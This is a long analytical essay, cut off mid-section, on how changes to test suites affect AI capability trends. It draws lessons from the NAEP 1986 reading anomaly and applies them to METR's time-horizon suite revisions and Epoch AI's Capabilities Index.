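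Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected the changes to the test but could not estimate their effect from the existing data, because NAEP had not given the old booklets to a comparable group in 1986. An outside panel led by Haertel also blamed the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel also pointed out that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. But one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

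In 1988, NAEP separated the two explanations with an experiment. It drew two random samples of pupils at each age. One sample took the 1984 test under the 1984 procedures, and the other took the 1986 test under the 1986 procedures. Both samples came from the same population in the same year, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the test. NAEP then subtracted this difference from the change it had first calculated to estimate the real change between 1984 and 1986.

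*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports that the tests differed by 2 to 8 points, depending on age, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. At ages 13 and 17, the effect of the new test was larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Chall was therefore right that reading had declined, but the new test caused most of the alarming fall in scores.

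The 13-year-olds' scores had gone up. If their reading had really got slightly worse, the new booklets must have made the test easier for them and harder for the 17-year-olds, so a single correction for all ages would have been wrong.

The experiment measured the combined effect of all the changes, so it can't show how much was due to the ink and how much to the order of the questions. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributed the fall partly to the order and context of the questions. NAEP didn't publish the 1986 results, because its staff did not fully understand them.

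Albert Beaton drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." People often leave out his next sentence, in which he conceded that nobody can follow the rule precisely in practice. NAEP repeats whole blocks of questions unchanged and assumes that any alteration matters until a study shows otherwise. In AI evaluations, the measure can change even when every task stays the same, for instance if the models get a better scaffold or a larger budget.

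### Shift and stretch

A mismatch between two suites affects a trend line very differently depending on whether it is constant or grows with difficulty. Suppose that a model with horizon *h*<sub>old</sub> on the old suite has the following horizon on the new one:

$$h_{\text{new}} = c \times h_{\text{old}}^{\,k}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a shift and a stretch:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \log_2 c + k \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

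If the old horizon doubles every *D* days, then log₂ *h*<sub>old</sub> = *a* + *t*/*D*, where *t* is the release date in days and *a* is the value at the start. Substituting gives

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = (\log_2 c + ka) + \frac{k}{D}\,t$$

The new slope is *k*/*D*, so the new doubling time is *D*/*k*. The factor *c* appears only in the constant term, so it shifts the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time.

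This is closely related to *linear equating*, a standard method for school tests. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* explains that linear equating adjusts the scores on one test until their mean and standard deviation match those on another. Evaluators can do this with the log horizons of models tested on both suites. The ratio of the standard deviations gives *k*, and the means then give *c*.

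Here are four invented models, released 400 days apart, with their horizons in minutes:

| Release day | Old suite | Shift: *c* = 2, *k* = 1 | Stretch: *c* = 1, *k* = 1.25 | Mismatch only above 64 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 400 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| 800 | 64 | 128 | 181 | 64 |
| 1,200 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Doubling time | 200 days | 200 days | 160 days | 200 days, then 133 |

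The shift doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time at 200 days, while the stretch shortens the doubling time to 200/1.25 = 160 days. If the trend continues with neither adjustment, the horizon reaches a month of human work (167 hours) about 1,060 days after the last model on the old suite. The shift reduces this to about 860 days and the stretch to about 530.

Levels are therefore more fragile than slopes, which change only if the mismatch grows or shrinks with difficulty. In the most misleading case, shown in the last column, the suites agree on short tasks but diverge on long ones, so progress seems to speed up after day 800 even though the models are the same.

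A constant shift can cause the same illusion if evaluators splice results from the two suites. Suppose they keep the old-suite horizons for the first three models and use the new suite, with *c* = 2, only for the fourth. The series is then 4, 16, 64 and 512, as in the last column. The shift leaves the slope unchanged only if every point comes from the same suite or evaluators correct for the shift.

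In practice, linking two versions of a test often takes more than adding the same number to every score. When NAEP changed its procedures in 2004, it ran a *bridge study*, giving both versions to comparable samples. The new version lowered the average reading score of 9-year-olds by 3 points, from 219 to 216. But it lowered the 90th-percentile score by only 1 point, from 264 to 263, and the 10th-percentile score by 7, from 169 to 162. The gap between those percentiles widened by about 6%, from 95 points to 101. Haertel's explanation, prepared for the National Assessment Governing Board, is that the new procedures excluded fewer pupils with disabilities, so part of the change was in the population tested. NAEP started a new trend line instead of applying one correction to all scores.

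### What a sound handover needs

Finding *c* and *k* requires running the old and new suites on the same models. One model isn't enough, because a horizon of 256 minutes on the old suite and 512 on the new one fits a pure shift with *c* = 2 and a pure stretch with *k* = 1.125 equally well. Two models can separate the shift from the stretch, but at least three are needed to show whether the relationship bends.

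The models should also be far apart in ability. Suppose the comparison between a model's two horizons is typically off by half a doubling. If two models' old horizons are three doublings apart, the estimate of *k* will have a typical error of about 0.24. If the true *k* is 1 and the old doubling time is 200 days, the converted doubling time could easily fall between 160 and 260 days. With six doublings between the models, the range narrows to about 180 to 230 days.

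To link two suites through shared models, each of those models must pass some tasks and fail others on both suites. A model's horizon is unreliable if it has saturated the old suite or fails nearly everything on the new one, so the suites have to overlap in difficulty. If the old suite works for horizons from one minute to eight hours and the new one from one hour to 200, only models with horizons between one and eight hours, a range of three doublings, can link them. A new suite containing only tasks that current models fail may be useful for years, but at first it can't be linked to any other suite through shared models.

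AI evaluators can run old models on new tasks, provided that the developers still make those models available. This is a big advantage over NAEP, which couldn't bring back the 9-year-olds of 1984 to take the 1986 test. Evaluators should use the same scaffold, budget and scoring rules on both suites. If they want to change the scaffold too, they need to run some models with both versions. Otherwise, they will repeat the mistake of 1986 and be unable to separate the effect of the new scaffold from that of the new tasks.

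Zwick and colleagues also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after two consecutive assessments. An AI evaluator could similarly test one more generation of models before letting new tasks affect the headline trend. This would delay the change, which is hard to accept when the old suite is already close to saturation. Publishing both results for the same models on separate lines is quicker and shows readers the size of the break.

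Even a careful link between tests leaves some error, and the errors build up. Haertel warns that NAEP's comparisons become less accurate over longer periods for this reason. Four links with independent errors of about 20% each would leave the level uncertain by about 44%. NAEP has spread its links over half a century, but at the rate models now saturate task suites, an AI trend line could need four in less than a decade.

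## What changed when METR revised its suite in January 2026

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced its original March 2025 task suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with a larger one called TH1.1. METR measured some models on both suites, so any difference between a model's two horizons can't come from the model itself.

### What METR changed

METR removed 15 of TH1's 170 tasks and added 73, bringing the total to 228. The new tasks all come from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, but they had since passed its quality checks. It also updated 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition of 27, the human completion time of 13, and both for the other 13. The remaining 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, carried over unchanged. Most of the tasks METR changed or removed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or scoring that a model could easily exploit.

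The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31 in TH1.1. METR had timed people on six of the 14 but only five of the 31, and the human times for the other 26 are estimates.

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one on TH1. It left out some of the others because their developers had withdrawn them, and a few, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR also moved from Vivaria, testing software it built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

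METR changed the tasks, some of the human completion times and the software at once, much as NAEP changed several things together in its 1986 reading test. But METR could run a few models on old and new tasks in both old and new software, which makes it possible to separate some of the effects.

### Older models fell and newer models rose

METR's announcement compares the horizons of seven models on both suites. They are in minutes, with 95% intervals:

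| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

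Fairly small changes in success rates can produce differences of this size. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope β on the original suite at roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model's chance of success on a task as long as its old horizon drops from 50% to about 41% if its horizon falls by 35%, and rises to about 59% if its horizon grows by 55%. These changes matter for the trend because they have opposite signs at its two ends.

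The revision shortened the estimated doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 188 days to 148. OpenAI released the two models 877 days apart, in March 2023 and August 2025. On TH1, their horizons are 5.4 and 138 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings. On TH1.1, they are 3.5 and 214 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings. GPT-4's fall and GPT-5's rise each account for about 0.63 of a doubling, so half of the apparent speed-up between these two models comes from a lower estimate for a model that was almost three years old when METR revised the suite.

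The trend lines changed in the same way. These are METR's doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where it published them:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5, using TH1 values for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The doubling time since 2023 is 20% shorter on the new suite. METR describes this as progress being 20% more rapid, but the rate of doubling is 26% higher, and the time horizon grows by a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6.

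In the shift-and-stretch formula, the change in the trend since 2023 is a stretch of *k* = 165.3/130.8, or about 1.26. METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but different sets of models, which might have caused some of the change. It probably caused little, because linear equating on the seven models in the table gives almost the same value, *k* = 1.27. Under that conversion, a horizon of about an hour is the same on both suites, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 56 minutes, hardly moves. Shorter horizons become shorter on TH1.1 and longer ones become longer.

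The stretch is uneven, and for the five models from 2025 alone, *k* is only 1.06. The doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, is 115 days on TH1 and 113 on TH1.1. The revision therefore added very little evidence that progress sped up during 2025. It mainly widened the gap between the GPT-4 generation and the 2025 models.

That gap is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in this range, so a fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may reflect quite a small difference in ability.

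### What the steeper line does to forecasts

If the time horizon keeps growing from Claude Opus 4.5's value at its rate since 2023, it reaches a month of human work in March 2028 on TH1 and in September 2027 on TH1.1. Nearly all of this six-month difference comes from TH1.1's steeper slope, and less than three weeks comes from its higher starting point.

When Cotra forecast in January 2026 what the best time horizon would be at the end of the year, she had to choose which trend to extrapolate. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at around 40. Starting from about five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 165 days gives about 27 hours at the end of 2026. The TH1.1 trend since 2023, a doubling time of 131 days, gives about 42 hours, which Cotra considered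 fairly unlikely.

The five models METR added in February, including Claude Opus 4.6, changed the trend line less than the new tasks had. According to the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 122.6 days on 20 February, eight days shorter than in January. The change of suite had shortened it by about 35 days.

The January trends on both suites were also slightly too steep, because METR had not yet corrected its regularization mistake. But the mistake affected both sets of estimates, so it can't be the main reason they differ.

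### The long-run trend stayed the same partly by construction

The doubling time for 2019–2025 is 195.8 days on TH1 and 196.5 on TH1.1, but this match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two trends share some of their data. METR didn't run any model from before 2023 on the new tasks, and instead reused the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the TH1.1 trend. These three points have a lot of influence on the slope because they are the earliest.

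Suppose GPT-2's horizon is two seconds. It came out 2,366 days before GPT-5, and these are the doubling times between pairs of models:

| Models | TH1 | Stitched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 203 days | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
| GPT-2 to GPT-5 | 197 days | 187 days |

Over the whole period, the doubling time changes by only 5%. GPT-5's rise of 0.63 doublings is small compared with the 12 doublings since GPT-2, and GPT-4's fall has no effect because GPT-4 is in the middle of the period. But the trend line, which was nearly straight, now bends clearly at GPT-4. The change is fainter in METR's fits. METR reports that the stitched trend is slightly less linear than the original and fits the points slightly less well.

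In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. By January 2026, with newer models included, the rate since 2023 was 18% higher than the long-run rate on TH1 and 50% higher on TH1.1. Adding newer models therefore produced a modest gap between the two rates, and the new tasks made it much wider. This suite alone can't settle whether progress really sped up around 2024.

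The stitching may still be harmless. The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on SWAA's questions, which take people a few seconds, and TH1.1 still has 66 of them. The added tasks are all from HCAST and take people about a minute or more, so the two models would probably get much the same horizons on TH1.1 as before. This is less certain for GPT-3.5, because it already passed nearly all the SWAA questions and its horizon depends more on the shortest HCAST tasks. The stitched trend is therefore a reasonable estimate of long-run growth, but its agreement with the TH1 trend provides little independent evidence because the two share their oldest points.

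### New estimates inside the old intervals

METR also says that the new horizons generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The one exception among the seven models is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose TH1.1 horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The new doubling time since 2023, 130.8 days, is only just inside the TH1 interval, which starts at 129 days. The old doubling time of 165.3 days is outside the TH1.1 interval, which ends at 161 days.

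It is also easier for a new estimate to fall inside the old interval than it appears. The intervals allow for an entirely new draw of tasks, but METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks in some form, so the old and new estimates should be much closer together than estimates from two independent draws. METR acknowledges this problem in its announcement.

A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap between 165 and 131 days at about 1.4 standard errors if the suites were independent, which is unremarkable. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is about two standard errors, and at 0.7 it is about 2.6. Tasks drawn from the same distribution would rarely produce a gap that large. The true correlation must be well above zero, but its value depends on how much the shared tasks influence the recent part of the trend.

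The revision made some horizons more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1, mostly because TH1.1 has more long tasks.

### Separating the tasks from the software

METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a relatively small share to the new software. It ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. Their horizons in minutes were:

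| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Doublings from GPT-4o to o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The last row, calculated from the horizons, shows how each change affects the slope. Changing only the tasks adds about 0.9 doublings between GPT-4o and o3, while changing only the software adds about 0.3. Both changes together add 1.2, so the tasks account for roughly three-quarters of the increase. This supports METR's view, though the software's share is not negligible. The figures are rough because METR rounds GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks to whole minutes and every horizon has a wide interval.

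METR also ran two newer models on the old tasks in both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. So switching to Inspect didn't consistently raise newer models' horizons.

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold, including the prompts, helped them perform slightly better. In a task-by-task comparison across the five models, 51 tasks had higher average scores in Vivaria and 31 in Inspect, which METR attributes mostly to those two models. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone could easily produce that many in about 170 tests at the 5% level, so there is no sign that the new software broke particular tasks.

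METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old software, before the model became unavailable. Its horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because the software stayed the same, the cause must be the revised tasks or chance. The only other model in the TH1.1 series that METR ran in Vivaria is o1-preview.

### A different distribution of difficulty

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, 𝒟, from which evaluators draw the suite. If 𝒟 changes, a model's horizon can change even if its abilities and all the human times stay the same. On this definition, TH1 and TH1.1 measure slightly different quantities, so both trends can be correct. METR accepts this and considers the new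 suite good enough to justify the change. Its results page keeps the two sets of estimates as separate series.

Nobody has specified 𝒟 in advance. A week before the revision, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) conceded in a note on the method's limitations that the distribution behind the suite is not very well defined. An evaluator could add a different set of 73 sensible software tasks and get a different slope. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than twice the largest change that ErnestScribbler found from uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans.

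A change in distribution is only one possible cause of the stretch. METR also corrected faulty scoring, rewrote confusing instructions and gave 26 tasks new human times. A strong model that had failed a task because of confusing instructions might now pass it, which would raise its horizon, while a model that had passed by exploiting faulty scoring might now fail. Because these changes correct errors, the TH1.1 slope is the better estimate if they explain most of the stretch, but there is less reason to prefer either slope if the 73 added tasks explain it.

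Analysts could test this by refitting both trends on only the 102 unchanged tasks. METR has published individual run results for both suites. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses them and counts 41,629 runs for TH1 and 24,008 for TH1.1. If the unchanged tasks gave the same doubling time in both sets of runs, the software and random variation would be minor causes. Adding the corrected tasks and then the new ones would show which of them steepened the line. The estimates would be noisy, since many of the unchanged tasks are probably SWAA questions that every recent model passes.

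Most of the human times for the long tasks are estimates, and refitting can't correct errors in them. Kwa's note includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in these times could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa was not very worried about the long-run trend, because the suite's human times span a factor of about 10,000. But from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 grew by a factor of only about 90, or 6.5 doublings. If overestimated task times had doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, a trend through these two models would contain one false doubling. Removing it would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 155, which would undo most of the difference between the two suites' doubling times.

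An error that large is unlikely, since Opus 4.5's horizon also depends on shorter tasks that people completed under timed conditions. When METR capped human times at eight hours as a check, recent horizons fell by at most 15%. A 15% drop at the end of this two-model trend would lengthen the doubling time only from 131 to about 136 days.

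## Adding much longer tasks: METR's November 2026 suite

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but couldn't establish one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged the model to be roughly on trend, and probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement is weak evidence that the trend continued, because METR based it partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

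In September, METR (2026) depended even more on the developer, basing its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. In Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests conceptual reasoning.

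On 20 November, METR published results that include TH2, its new suite of much longer tasks. The update also includes more open-ended work, which a program can't grade.

### Human times for tasks that are too long to time

Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Two successful attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. About half of the attempts METR collected for its first suite failed, so the cost could be nearly twice that unless people gave up early.

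METR can't save time by dividing a task among several people, because it counts a task as long only if the work can't easily be split into independent pieces. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A task that takes a person a month therefore takes at least a month to time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grows by about 21% during that month.

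Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology news site Paktechstan. METR already relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in TH1.1. To estimate times, METR asks experts and also uses the time someone took to complete the task during quality checks. A tester who already knows the task may finish it faster than a newcomer.

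The effect on the horizons depends on whether the errors are independent. METR found earlier that four out of five expert guesses come within a factor of four of the true time, which implies a typical error of about 1.6 doublings per task. If 20 such tasks had equal influence on a model's horizon and their errors were independent, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving the horizon uncertain by about 27%. With five tasks, the uncertainty would be about 62%. Adding long tasks can therefore make the estimate more precise even if nobody has timed them.

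Adding tasks doesn't correct the horizons if all the estimates of human time are wrong in the same direction. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler also identified a bias that could change the doubling time, but did not have the data to test it. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, they probably finished sooner than an average professional would have. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and so would the newest models' horizons, which would make progress look slower than it was. Switching to estimated times will make horizons jump where estimated tasks replace measured ones if the estimates describe an average professional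 while the measured times come from unusually skilled ones.

Longer tasks probably also make testing slower. METR does roughly 1,000 runs to measure one model on TH1.1. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice it takes at least one or two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need fixing and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

### A work week, and a doubling time of 3.6 months

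Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the news site The Information and gives no confidence intervals, no success rate on the week-long tasks and no start date for the trend.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow tenfold each year. Both Faisal and Newsroom America write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 paper gave seven months, for models going back to 2019. Four months is METR's estimate from February 2026 for models released since 2023. These are the main estimates so far:

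| Suite and date of estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7.0 months | 3.3-fold |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| TH1.1, February 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.0 months | 7.9-fold |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| Update with TH2, November 2026 | – | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

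The 3.6-month doubling time can't be soundly compared with METR's earlier estimates, because the periods and the tasks both differ. Comparing it with the original paper's seven months would suggest that progress has become almost twice as fast, while comparing it with January's 2.9 months for models since 2024 would suggest a slowdown.

A model like the first GPT-4 would fail nearly all very long tasks, so they can't be used to measure its horizon. Any systematic error in these tasks' estimated times therefore mainly affects the newest points, and distorts the slope more when the trend covers a shorter period.

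Suppose a model released in mid-September 2026 has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The table gives the average doubling time between each of four earlier models and this one, using the earlier models' TH1.1 horizons from January. The last column assumes that the estimated human times were twice the true times, so the new model's true horizon is 20 hours.

| Earlier model | TH1.1 horizon | Doubling time if the new horizon is 40 hours | If it is 20 hours |
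|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 4.5 months | 5.0 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 3.5 months | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 3.8 months | 5.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 3.3 months | 5.1 months |

Each figure in the table uses only two models, so it is cruder than a fitted trend. An error in the human times affects the estimate of recent growth more than the average since GPT-4. Halving the new horizon adds half a month to the doubling time since GPT-4 and almost two months to the doubling time since Claude Opus 4.5. Progress since Opus 4.5 looks much faster than the average since GPT-4 if the new horizon is 40 hours, but almost the same if it is 20 hours.

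There is no evidence that the estimates are too long by a factor of two, and they could also be too short. But an error of that size is smaller than the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's test, so the new suite alone isn't enough to show that progress sped up in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks, because multiplying human time by the same factor may not always increase the difficulty for AI by the same amount.

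Forecasts of the next milestone now depend more on the estimate of the current horizon than they did in 2025. A month of human work (167 hours) is only about two doublings beyond a 40-hour horizon. Reaching it would take a little over seven months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about nine with January's 4.3 months. If the current horizon is actually 20 hours, it would take 3.6 months longer even at the faster rate. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, an error in the doubling time would have moved the forecast date by years.

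A work-week horizon is also well above Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The new tasks may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May, using TH1.1.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The growth in time horizons may not carry over to work whose results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR therefore included some tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research.

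In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These statements can both be true if the bar is lower than METR's standard for a design it would use. A model might produce a competent evaluation that duplicates an existing one or costs too much to run. The press accounts are right that the models produced nothing METR wanted to use, but this does not mean the models failed to improve.

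If METR counted only useful designs, old and new models would both score zero, and the task would show as little about their progress as RE-Bench did about the early GPT models. Graded scores show the improvement, but they have no unit like human time, so there is no way to tell how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". These results therefore can't extend the time-horizon trend.

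A score of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If none of ten independent designs is useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). If none of fifty is useful, the limit falls to about 6%.

Scorers can change their standards too. Researchers who have read many AI-written designs may become stricter about familiar weaknesses or get used to them. Evaluators could guard against this by having the same people score a mix of old and new designs without knowing which model wrote each one. This would help keep scores comparable over time, as repeating old questions does for a school test.

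In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such arguments have no answer key, so the test has to use human judgement as its standard. This creates a different kind of ceiling. If the test rewards agreement with human scores, a model that judges arguments better than the people who set the standard will lose marks wherever it disagrees with them. The models tested in November had not reached human performance, so this isn't yet a problem for interpreting their results.

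Earlier evaluations had found similar weaknesses. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. A longer horizon on well-specified tasks wouldn't necessarily show whether a model had overcome either problem.

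METR included only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, a researcher on the November update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and that he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

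### Tasks from inside AI companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures give horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations for the same models are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam made little use of data from Anthropic, which has released less detail. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

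This gap doesn't show that METR's November measurements are wrong, because Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not results from TH2. Part of the gap may also come from differences in whose working time is measured. If the companies' human times refer to employees who already know the project, a difference like the 5- to 18-fold one between METR's contractors and maintainers would reduce OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

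Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Employees' familiarity with their projects can't explain the slower rise if it shortens human times by the same factor throughout. A changing mix of work might explain it, since employees don't assign a fixed suite of tasks. If they give better models messier problems, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat or fall even as the models improve.

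## Joining dozens of benchmarks into one index

METR has to write harder tasks whenever models catch up with its suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, builds a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), mostly from scores that models have already received on existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the research.

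The index links benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one of them. The scale can therefore remain usable after any single benchmark saturates, as long as enough models have scores on both new and older benchmarks.

### One curve for each benchmark

The formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

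where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans to complete. Epoch has no such times, so it estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together from the benchmark scores. It also fits a slope to each benchmark, whereas METR fits one to each model.

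A benchmark has a steep slope if its problems are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve a few of them can soon solve the rest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's present scale, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At 166 points, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the formula predicts 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML. WeirdML can therefore still separate the best models after ARC-AGI has saturated.

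### Fixing the zero and the unit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values (L² regularization with a strength of 0.1) keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

The data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the benchmarks together.

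As in the Rasch model, scores alone don't determine where zero lies on the scale. They don't determine the unit either, since doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, capability is 1.60 for the first GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 2.65 for GPT-5.

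### A chain of four scores

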